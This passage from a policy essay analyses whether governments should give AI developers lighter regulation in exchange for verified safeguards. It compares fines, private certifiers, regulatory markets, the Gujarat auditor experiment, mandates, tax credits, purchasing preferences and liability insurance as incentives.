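| California SB 53 | $1 million | 95% |
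| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315, later violations | $3 million | 87% |
| EU AI Act, for Pennick | About $21 million | 49% |
| EU AI Act, for a developer with a $6 billion turnover | $180 million | 10% |

A state could raise the total fine by counting each false statement as a separate violation, but California would need 180 violations to reach $180 million. Only the EU's fines grow with company size, and even they might be too small if the credit were protection from lawsuits. If that protection were worth $200 million and the chance of detection were 10%, the fine would have to exceed $1.8 billion.

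The formula sets a higher fine than is needed to deter firms that could profit from an honest upgrade. In the four-firm example, A gains $12 million by upgrading honestly, so a fine above $60 million makes honesty its better choice. B gains only $5 million, so its fine must exceed $130 million. Only C, which can't profit from an honest upgrade, requires the full $180 million.

Companies caught cheating also risk their reputations. Arbel, who supports tax credits for safety research, admits that auditors may struggle to distinguish safety spending from capability spending. He proposes audits and formal attestations, but also argues that a company with plenty of money for capability research would be irrational to devise an elaborate scheme to misuse a modest subsidy. This argument is persuasive for modest rewards but much less so for immunity from lawsuits, which could outweigh any damage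 to a company's reputation.

Very large fines can also deter careful firms, because a regulator may mistake an honest failure for fraud. Suppose D has good safeguards and is deciding whether to apply for the $20 million credit, and the fine for faking is $180 million. If D thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the regulator will wrongly accuse it after some future attack succeeds, it is better off not applying. To avoid driving such firms away, the regulator would have to prove that a developer knew its claims were false, which would require the developer's internal test results and messages.

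## Would competing certifiers accept weaker safeguards?

Many proposals for checking safeguards rely on private certifiers, partly because governments struggle to hire people who can test frontier models. The developer usually chooses and pays its certifier, which gives the certifier a reason to be lenient.

### How a developer's choice can lower the standard

Suppose Pennick pays a certifier $2 million a year, and the certifier finds that Pennick's filter falls short of the standard. If the certifier refuses a certificate, Pennick loses a $20 million credit and the certifier probably loses a client, so both benefit financially if it grants one anyway. The people a criminal might later harm with the wrongly certified model have no say in the contract.

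Standards can fall even if every certifier is honest. Developers with weak safeguards will tend to choose the certifiers with easier tests, which will take business from stricter ones. Pennick could also apply to several certifiers and not disclose the refusals. It has a 66% chance of getting at least one certificate if three certifiers each have a 30% chance of mistakenly passing its filter and their mistakes are independent. A regulator could make refusals harder to hide by requiring developers to register every application before testing begins.

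### The case for regulatory markets

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark argue that governments can use competition without letting it lower standards. Hadfield is an academic at Johns Hopkins University, and Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would have to buy regulatory services under their proposal.

The government would decide what outcome it wanted, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It would then license several private regulators that had each shown their methods could achieve that outcome. Every company in the industry would have to hire one, but could choose which and switch later. The private regulators would write requirements, monitor their clients and collect fines.

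Certifiers would compete on cost and method, which would give them a reason to invent better tests. The level of safety would not be open to competition, because the government would measure the results and could suspend, restrict or revoke the licence of any certifier that fell short.

Hadfield and Clark describe a market for testing whether frontier AI models could help someone make a biological weapon. Developers would have to hire a licensed testing company by a set date. A government expert group would license companies whose work justified "high confidence" that a model could withstand the best known attacks. The group would keep reassessing the companies and could adopt more specific measures as it learned more.

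Under Hadfield and Clark's scheme, developers can't opt out or earn lighter obligations, but a lenient private regulator could still win clients from stricter ones. Hadfield and Clark want switching to be easy so that private regulators have to keep improving, but this also makes a developer's threat to leave a strict regulator more believable. A private regulator therefore has to fear losing its licence more than losing a client.

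Hadfield and Clark expect supervision to become easier because a government might oversee five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 companies, and those regulators would have a reason to expose cheating by their competitors. But frontier AI has far fewer than 1,000 companies, and they concede that an industry of two or three developers could hardly support a competitive market. If five developers each hired a different certifier, every certifier would depend on one client for all its frontier work.

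Outcomes are also harder to measure for frontier AI than for cars. A government can count road accidents, but a strict certifier and a lax one may both go years without a catastrophe. So in the bioweapons example, the expert group has to judge the quality of the testing, which requires much of the expertise that governments lack. Hadfield and Clark accept that the government would still need more technical staff and a substantial budget.

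Hadfield and Clark give two examples of weak oversight. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies were legally protected from liability for mistaken ratings, and no government body formally supervised them. Before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the US aviation regulator relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own systems, while government inspectors repeatedly warned that oversight was inadequate. Both cases support their insistence on active supervision, but also show that governments can fail to provide it even in finance and aviation, which they have regulated for decades.

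### Paying private regulators to stay vigilant

Governments could also influence private regulators through how they pay them. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market in which a private regulator decides whether to invest in good testing. Investing costs 1 unit and raises the regulator's chance of catching an unsafe company from zero to 60%.

In a model by Bova and colleagues, two competing AI companies see what the regulator has chosen and then decide whether to work safely or rush. Rushing makes a company more likely to win the race but risks a disaster. If the regulator catches a company rushing, it makes the company work at half the normal safe speed. Bova and colleagues concentrate on conditions in which society would prefer both companies to be safe but both would rush if left alone. Under these conditions, good testing can get the companies to work safely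 if the regulator is vigilant, though they still rush if it is lax.

The government cannot directly see which regulators have invested. Suppose it can offer each of them 1.2 units. The table shows what a regulator would earn after costs if companies respond to its choice in this way.

| Government payment | Profit with good testing | Profit without it | Better choice for the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
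| Flat payment to every regulator | 0.2 | 1.2 | Do not invest |
| Bounty for catching unsafe companies | −1 | 0 | Do not invest |
| Payment withdrawn if the regulator misses an unsafe company | 0.2 | 0 | Invest |

A bounty fails because good testing deters the violations that would earn it. Raising the bounty doesn't help, since a regulator with no violations to catch still earns nothing. Bova and colleagues add that bounties could tempt regulators to exaggerate or invent violations. They recommend a "vigilant incentive", which withdraws payment from regulators that miss violations, because it rewards them for deterring unsafe work as well as for catching it.

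In simulations, 50 regulators and 50 companies gradually copied whichever of their peers did best. Bounties had almost no effect on anyone's behaviour. Vigilant incentives led many, but not all, regulators to invest. One reason is complacency. If companies become safe whatever the regulator does, a regulator can stop testing and earn 1.2 instead of 0.2. Some companies then start rushing again.

Regulators also become less vigilant when the prize for rushing is so large that companies rush even under a good regulator. The regulator then keeps its payment only if it catches both companies, which happens 36% of the time. Its expected payment is 0.43 units, less than the cost of testing. The government would have to offer about 2.8 units to make testing worthwhile. Bova and colleagues see some benefit in this lapse, because companies aren't slowed down when society would gain from speed. They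 also find that larger payments make sense when a disaster would do enough harm to outsiders, the kind frontier AI laws are meant to prevent.

The scheme depends on the government discovering what private regulators miss. In the model, it always does. If it discovered only one miss in ten, a lax regulator would keep its payment 90% of the time, and the government would have to offer more than 10 units, ten times the cost of good testing.

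Bova and colleagues don't model collusion, but they expect companies to pay more to regulators likely to judge them favourably. In the table, a vigilant regulator earns only 0.2 more than a lax one, so a developer could cancel that advantage by paying lax regulators an extra 0.3. This is a reason to stop developers from choosing and paying their certifiers at all.

### What happened when polluters stopped choosing their auditors

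*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that tested that change in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, certain highly polluting factories there had been required to hire private auditors, who measured their air and water pollution three times a year and reported to the state's pollution control board.

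The sample was 473 plants in Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 to the new system and left 240 in the old one. In the new system, they assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent teams re-measured pollution at a random sample of the plants. *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013) reports that these teams re-examined 20% of audits. In the second year, auditors in the new system also received a bonus for accurate reports, according to 3ie (2019), which funds evaluations of development programmes.

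J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India* explains how the researchers judged the accuracy of the auditors' readings. The independent teams visited soon after the auditors and measured six water pollutants and three air pollutants, using the same technology and procedures, so the researchers could compare the two sets of readings.

Under Gujarat's old audit system, auditors systematically reported pollution just below the legal limit, although the true level was typically higher. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to submit a false reading, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*.

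The state used the more accurate reports to enforce its pollution laws, and within six months air and water pollution was significantly lower at plants in the new system than at the others. Esther Duflo, one of the researchers, said the dirtiest plants had reduced their pollution. In 2015 the pollution control board added random assignment of auditors to its rules.

Random assignment avoids the selection bias that made the American voluntary programmes hard to judge. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that auditors report more honestly when the companies they audit no longer choose and pay them and someone checks their work. But the researchers introduced these changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Random rechecks might have caused most of the improvement.

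Rechecks would need to be more frequent in AI because each certifier would have fewer clients. An auditor who falsified reports on ten plants, each with a 20% chance of a recheck, would have an 89% chance of being rechecked at least once. At the same recheck rate, a certifier with only two AI developers as clients would have a 36% chance. With so few developers, a government could afford to recheck every certificate.

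Rechecks are also less informative for an AI filter than for a factory's smoke, because the certifier and the team rechecking its work might both miss the same attack. Rechecks would more reliably catch a certifier that hid bad results than one that didn't know what to test.

The Gujarat plants also had no choice about being audited. A developer considering a voluntary credit might stay out if it couldn't choose who examined its models, so the government would have to offer a larger reward or make the audits compulsory.

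### Ball's protections and California's doubts

Ball designed his voluntary scheme to discourage developers from seeking out the most lenient certifier. If the government revoked a certifier's licence for negligence, every developer it had certified would lose its legal protection, including those that had done nothing wrong. Developers would therefore have a reason to avoid certifiers with careless clients.

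Suppose a lenient certifier would save Pennick $5 million a year on safeguards, and legal protection is worth $20 million a year. If Pennick would lose one year's protection upon revocation, the yearly chance of revocation must exceed 25% before Pennick is better off with a strict certifier. If the protection is worth $200 million a year, the chance need only exceed 2.5%. Ball's penalty therefore works best when the reward is large. However, it deters only developers that could satisfy a strict certifier, because a developer that could get protection only from a lenient one has nothing to lose by trying.

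The government might also hesitate to use the penalty, as OSHA did even with individual factories. If one certifier covered three of the five leading developers, revoking its licence would expose all three to lawsuits at once. Ball calls revocation a "blunt instrument", suitable only for serious misconduct. He also proposes that certifiers audit their developers every year, and that the government audit certifiers periodically before renewing their licences. These audits might catch a decline in standards earlier.

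Courts would provide another check, because Ball would withdraw protection from any developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Pennick could not rely on a lenient certificate if it knew its filter had failed and hid the fact. California's original bill, SB 813, had a much narrower exception, for intentional misconduct.

To keep certifiers independent, Ball suggests making their staff sell investments in AI companies, keeping people with recent industry jobs off their boards, and limiting the share of staff who come from the industry. These rules would reduce personal conflicts of interest, but a certifier would still lose income if it refused to certify a client.

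The Senate Judiciary Committee thought certifiers under SB 813 would have an "inherent conflict of interest". Its staff pointed out that the bill required the Attorney General to assess a certifier's independence but set no threshold or factors for doing so. A certifier could also win approval with a plan for one part of the AI market and then certify products in another. Civil society groups objected that the Attorney General could revoke approval only for "material" falsehoods, "systematic" failures or "significant" harm, so a certifier might keep its approval despite many smaller lapses.

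Most of these complaints concern the bill's weak supervision. They are weaker objections to Ball's proposal, in which the government audits certifiers instead of relying on the certifiers' reports. But both have the same conflict of interest, because developers choose their certifiers.

### Which protections the Gujarat result supports

SB 813's author amended the bill in 2025 to require rules making certifiers report on their directors, donors and income from certification. A later version, which the Assembly privacy committee analysed in July 2026, listed reasons for suspending or removing an auditor, including conflicts of interest, poor records and material misstatements in reports. Illinois will require each audit report to name the people involved, disclose their conflicts of interest and explain how the auditor manages those conflicts. The Great American AI Act, a draft in Congress,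 would let a federal centre set conflict-of-interest rules and suspend or revoke a certifier's licence.

The table compares these and other protections with what the researchers changed in Gujarat.

| Protection | Where it appears in AI proposals or laws | Part of the Gujarat experiment? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the developer assigns the auditor | None of those discussed here | Yes |
| Auditors receive their fees from a central pool | Anthropic's proposal, as one option | Yes |
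| Independent teams repeat some measurements | No direct equivalent; Ball's government audits come closest | Yes |
| Auditors earn more for accurate reports | Bova and colleagues' vigilant incentive is similar | Yes, in the second year |
| Fees cannot depend on the audit result | California and Illinois | Yes, through fixed fees |
| Auditors disclose conflicts of interest | Illinois and the 2025 version of SB 813 | No |
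| Government can remove an auditor's licence or status | Ball, Hadfield and Clark, California and the federal draft | No |

Legislators have mostly chosen protections that the Gujarat experiment did not test, such as disclosure and licence removal. These may still help, but the experiment provides no evidence that they would be enough. Banning fees that depend on the result is closer to what the researchers did, but it leaves out an important protection, because a developer that gets a bad report can still hire a different certifier the next year.

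Anthropic's suggestion of pooled funding has better support. Its framework would also leave evaluators largely free to publish concerns about a developer's conduct, as long as they protected confidential information. But the developer would still hire the evaluator, so a strict evaluator could lose future work even if the money came from a common fund. To follow Gujarat more closely, the government would have to assign the evaluator as well.

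With only a few competent evaluators, fully random assignment might send a biology specialist to test a model's hacking skills. The government could instead choose at random among those qualified for the job, and appoint them for several years so that a developer could not remove an evaluator after a bad report. This would give up some of the competition that Ball, like Hadfield and Clark, hopes will produce better methods. Evaluators could still compete to qualify, and the government could assign more work to those whose results were confirmed when others repeated the tests.

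### Competition between states and countries

Governments can also compete for developers by making it easy to qualify for lighter regulation. A state might gain jobs and tax revenue from a new laboratory, while most of the people its models could harm live elsewhere.

The form of the credit limits this competition. If Ohio gave certified developers a legal presumption that applied only under Ohio law, moving there would not protect Pennick from a lawsuit under California law. Governments of large markets can also set conditions for selling to their residents, wherever the developer is based. A race to offer easy credit is more likely if governments accept each other's certificates, because a developer could then get certified in the most lenient place and use the certificate in the others.

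Hadfield and Clark favour some mutual recognition because it would spare companies from satisfying a different regulator in every country. In their example, seven private regulators check facial recognition systems for fairness, and each of three countries licenses only those whose methods it trusts. A company whose regulator lacked a licence in one country might lobby that country to grant one. Hadfield and Clark also suggest that poorer countries could rely on the oversight that richer ones pay for. This would save money if the oversight were good, but would spread any mistakes to every country that relied on it.

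International competition also weakens Bova and colleagues' case for vigilant incentives. Their model assumes that good regulators affect all competing companies equally. A company that works safely may lose the race to a foreign rival with a lax regulator. Bova and colleagues expect large economies to resist enforcing rules that would put them behind their rivals.

So far, American states have not competed to weaken their frontier AI laws. New York and Illinois went further than California, and TechNet complained that state standards for certification conflicted, not that they were lax. But most leading American developers have their headquarters in California, so New York and Illinois had little to lose by being stricter. A national government that fears falling behind another country has a much stronger reason to accept a certificate that is easy to get.

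## Could other incentives do the same work with less risk?

A regulator that regulates a developer more lightly by mistake also loses some of the oversight that might have revealed the mistake. Governments can encourage safeguards without taking this risk by requiring or subsidising them, favouring developers that have them when buying AI, or making developers pay for the harm their models cause.

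| Incentive | Who pays | What somebody must verify | Does it reward going beyond the minimum? | Protection given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | The public, through weaker oversight or legal rights | That the safeguards work | Not with a single pass mark | Whatever the credit relaxes |
| Mandate | Developers and their customers | That the safeguards work | No | None |
| Subsidy or tax credit | Taxpayers | That the money went on safety | Yes, if each extra dollar earns more | None |
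| Purchasing preference | Government buyers | That the product meets the contract | Only if safer products win more contracts | None |
| Liability with insurance | Developers, through damages and premiums | What caused the harm, and usually whether the developer was careless | Yes, but less so if only careless developers pay | None, unless the law caps damages |

### How customers' losses reach the developer

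In Tsoy's model, an AI supplier earns back in fees only part of what its safety work is worth to its customers. In the paper's example, competing travel agencies use the same supplier's chatbot, which might give a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. An agency that expects fewer accidents will pay more for the chatbot, so the supplier can earn higher fees by making it safer.

The supplier first decides how much safety training to do. Each agency then negotiates a fee, adds training of its own and competes for customers. An agency's cost per sale is

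a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β.

Here n is the supplier's training and k is the agency's. The exponent ρ, which is below 1, reflects how well the supplier's general training carries over to the agency's work. The cost with a perfectly trained model is a, the extra cost of accidents is b, and β is how quickly training reduces that extra cost.

Suppose the supplier could spend $4 million on extra training that would save each of five agencies $1 million. The investment is worth making, since it would save $5 million in total. But if the supplier can capture only half of the saving in fees, it earns $2.5 million and doesn't invest. The agencies would gain by paying it more, but each negotiates alone. With ten agencies, the supplier would earn $5 million and invest.

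Competition makes agencies spend more on safety than would be best for their joint profit, because an agency with lower accident costs can take customers from its rivals. With five agencies whose services are halfway between unrelated and identical, Tsoy's formulas imply that a cut in one agency's costs is worth 2.3 times as much to that agency as to the industry. But competition also lowers profits, which reduces the reward for cutting costs. That reward falls by about 46% as the five agencies' services go from unrelated to fairly similar, then recovers by only about 2% as they become almost identical. Adding agencies makes each one invest less but the supplier invest more. Total safety therefore falls at first, and rises only once there are enough agencies for the supplier to do all the training.

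If agencies still do some training themselves, they cut back when audits lead the supplier to do more, so a moderate audit standard saves the industry money without making the chatbot safer. Safety improves only when the supplier's training alone exceeds the level the agencies would have reached anyway. A standard for the finished product avoids this problem.

Fines for accidents increase investment but reduce profits, which may slow the adoption of AI. Subsidies increase both investment and profits, at public expense, but they have to go to the right company. While agencies are still training the chatbot themselves, a small subsidy to the supplier mostly replaces the agencies' own spending. Transferring existing liability from the agencies to the supplier changes only the fee, because the supplier passes the cost back to the agencies.

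Tsoy assumes that enforcement is perfect, that the agencies are alike, and that AI lowers their costs only modestly. The model also omits catastrophes. This omission matters a great deal for frontier AI, because customers have no reason to pay more for a filter that protects only other people.

### Requiring safeguards without a reward

A mandate can bind careless developers that would never adopt safeguards voluntarily. In the earlier example of four firms, A and B upgraded in return for a $20 million credit, but C, whose upgrade cost $35 million, did not. If the law required the upgrade, all three would have to make it. They would avert $150 million of harm at a cost of $58 million, for a net gain of $92 million, and the regulator would keep all its oversight.

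In the same example, credit reduces harm by $55 million, and A and B spend $23 million on upgrades. The net benefit is $32 million, plus whatever society saves from the $60 million of credits. If the whole $60 million would have gone to unnecessary work, both policies have a net benefit of $92 million. If half of it would have gone to victims as damages, the mandate's net benefit is $30 million higher.

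Mistakes also do less damage under a mandate. If B fakes its safeguards, the mandate still averts $100 million of harm and the other obligations stay in force. Under the credit, the same deception cuts the benefit from $55 million to $5 million.

Developers have a reason to want a rule that binds everyone. In the filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic warns that delaying or restricting a model for safety could hurt its competitive position (reported by EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the company will not slow frontier development on its own (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). But a month later, Anthropic delayed training its next model while asking for mandatory checks on AI (reported by Sellers, *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should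 we be worried?*, 2026).

The main difficulty with a mandate is deciding what to require. A legislature that demands a particular kind of filter may choose one that attackers defeat within a year. If it demands "adequate" safeguards instead, the regulator has to judge them, which is as hard as judging whether they earn lighter regulation. Once a developer complies, the mandate gives it no reason to do more. A mandate also needs enough votes to pass over the objections of the companies it would bind.

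### Catalytic regulation

Arbel proposes "catalytic regulation", rewards for safety that governments could offer while binding rules are politically infeasible. One is a tax credit for safety research, modelled on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which encouraged drug companies to work on rare diseases. Those companies already had plenty of money, but the credit changed how they spent additional money. Arbel thinks a credit would have the same effect on AI laboratories.

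Unlike a single pass mark, a tax credit for safety research keeps rewarding a developer as it spends more, but it can be an expensive way to buy extra research. Suppose a developer spends $50 million a year on safety research and a 20% tax credit persuades it to spend $55 million. The government pays $11 million for $5 million of additional work. It could pay $1 million by rewarding only the increase, but the developer would then have to keep raising its spending to keep earning the credit. Either way, officials would need to distinguish safety research from capability research.

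Governments can also reward safety through what they buy. Arbel suggests giving developers that lead on safety priority in federal purchasing, faster security clearances and government data for safety research. (He would also streamline their regulatory compliance, which amounts to mitigation credit.) One advantage of a purchasing preference is that an agency can require access to test results in the contract and decline to renew it if the safeguards prove inadequate. Governments could also reward customers, for example with a 10% tax credit on what they pay for certified AI. This would encourage foreign developers who want American customers to improve their safeguards. But if all of Pennick's $700 million revenue qualified, the credit would cost the government $70 million a year.

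Relying on government buyers is risky because they may want fewer safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that President Trump told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Arbel cites the dispute as evidence that federal purchasing matters even to leading developers. It does matter, but here the government used it to punish a developer for keeping limits on its models.

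Arbel's cheapest idea is a presidential medal for AI safety, with winners required to publish some of their methods. He points to the Baldrige Award for quality, whose benefits one official estimate put at 820 times its costs. He also cites the low injury rates in OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs, although selection bias makes those rates weak evidence. Awarding a medal doesn't weaken any protection, so choosing the wrong winner would do much less damage than giving credit to the wrong recipient.

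The strongest argument for catalytic regulation is that it can begin before anyone knows what a good mandate would require, and may help them find out. Arbel compares AI safety to car safety before the three-point seat belt. His political argument looks weaker than when he made it in April 2026, because Illinois has since made audits compulsory. Tax credits also need votes in Congress, and they cost money.

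### Liability with insurance

Under liability, the regulator doesn't have to decide in advance whether a filter works. If the filter fails and somebody is hurt, the developer may have to pay damages, so it has an incentive to make any improvement that lowers the amount it expects to pay. But victims first have to show what happened. *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), from NTIA, a US government agency that advises on technology policy, explains that people harmed by AI may struggle to prove its role or even to recognise it. Developers' disclosures can help them, so relaxing disclosure requirements would also weaken liability.

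Damages also deter a company only up to the amount it can pay. A judgment of either $5 billion or $50 billion would bankrupt Pennick, so it has little financial reason to care about the difference. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, thought a sudden $20 billion liability could bankrupt many AI startups. But Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, so it could now survive one.

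Insurance can turn the distant threat of a lawsuit into a yearly bill. *Operational Agency* (2026) predicts that AI insurance will develop as cyber insurance did, with lower premiums for companies that adopt particular safety practices. An insurer has a better reason than a certifier to examine a filter carefully, because it pays if the filter fails. But competition for customers can make insurers careless, and they may charge too little for the risk.

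For now, insurers are mostly avoiding AI. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, reports that exclusions for AI are spreading through general and professional liability policies, and Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, proposes government measures to revive the market. Catastrophes are the hardest risk to insure. Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of cover, and Anthropic warns in its filing that the entire insurance industry may be unable to cover an AI catastrophe. Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover even its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

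Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, would require a few frontier developers to hold at least $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes. They could not use a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because such an insurer would have little reason to challenge the parent's decisions. He hopes they would form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and that it would invest in safety research they could all use. He expects little from a broader requirement with about $100 million of cover and many exclusions.

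Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects cover of a few hundred million dollars to cost 6% to 10% of the policy limit each year, and the market to fail for cover much above $500 million. If a mutual insurer could offer $2 billion of cover at 6%, Pennick would pay $120 million a year, or 17% of its revenue. If better filters cut that premium by a quarter, Pennick would save $30 million, which is more than the $20 million credit in the four-firm example, and the regulator would not have to relax any rules.

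The result also depends on what victims must prove. Under negligence law a developer pays only if it was careless, and Trout thinks courts usually judge this by comparing the developer with the rest of the industry. An insurer that covers every frontier developer would then want each to meet the usual standard but might prefer that the standard didn't rise, which Trout says would "raise the floor, but not necessarily the bar". Courts can demand more than common practice, though. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case in which a court faulted a tugboat's owner for not having a working radio aboard, even though most tugboats lacked one, because a radio would have cost little compared with the lost cargo. Trout prefers strict liability, under which a developer pays whether or not it was careless.

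Kierans and colleagues also suggest that a cap on damages, like the Price-Anderson Act's cap on liability for American nuclear accidents, could reward developers for adopting rigorous standards. A cap would make insurance easier to sell, but it is another form of liability protection. They acknowledge that the nuclear cap does not limit the harm an accident could cause.

### Where credit still has an advantage

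Regulatory credit for safeguards is most useful when a government can't afford subsidies and can't pass a mandate. Regulators can sometimes offer it without new legislation, for example by inspecting less often. It still costs money, because someone must test the safeguards, and it works only where the law already imposes a burden that developers would pay to avoid.

The relaxed obligation should be expensive for the developer to meet and add little protection once the developer's safeguards are known to work. If it never protects anyone, the legislature should abolish it for everyone.

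A good requirement to relax is a compulsory wait for outside evaluation before every minor update. Suppose Pennick releases four such updates a year, each of which would add 5% to its revenue, and each waits four weeks. If it never makes up the lost sales, the delays cost it about $11 million a year. Avoiding them would justify spending $8 million on better filters, but not $15 million. A regulator could let Pennick release an update before evaluation if outsiders had recently tested its filters thoroughly and the update added no dangerous capabilities. This exemption would reward developers for building strong filters, unlike the EU Code's exemption for near copies of an assessed model. The public would bear some risk for four weeks, but evaluators would still test the update and the regulator could still withdraw it.

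Exempting developers from incident reporting would be a bad way to reward safeguards. A developer whose safeguards work has few serious incidents to report, so the exemption would save it almost nothing. It would be worth most to a developer whose safeguards were failing, and it would hide those failures from the regulator, from victims who might sue and from insurers trying to price the risk.
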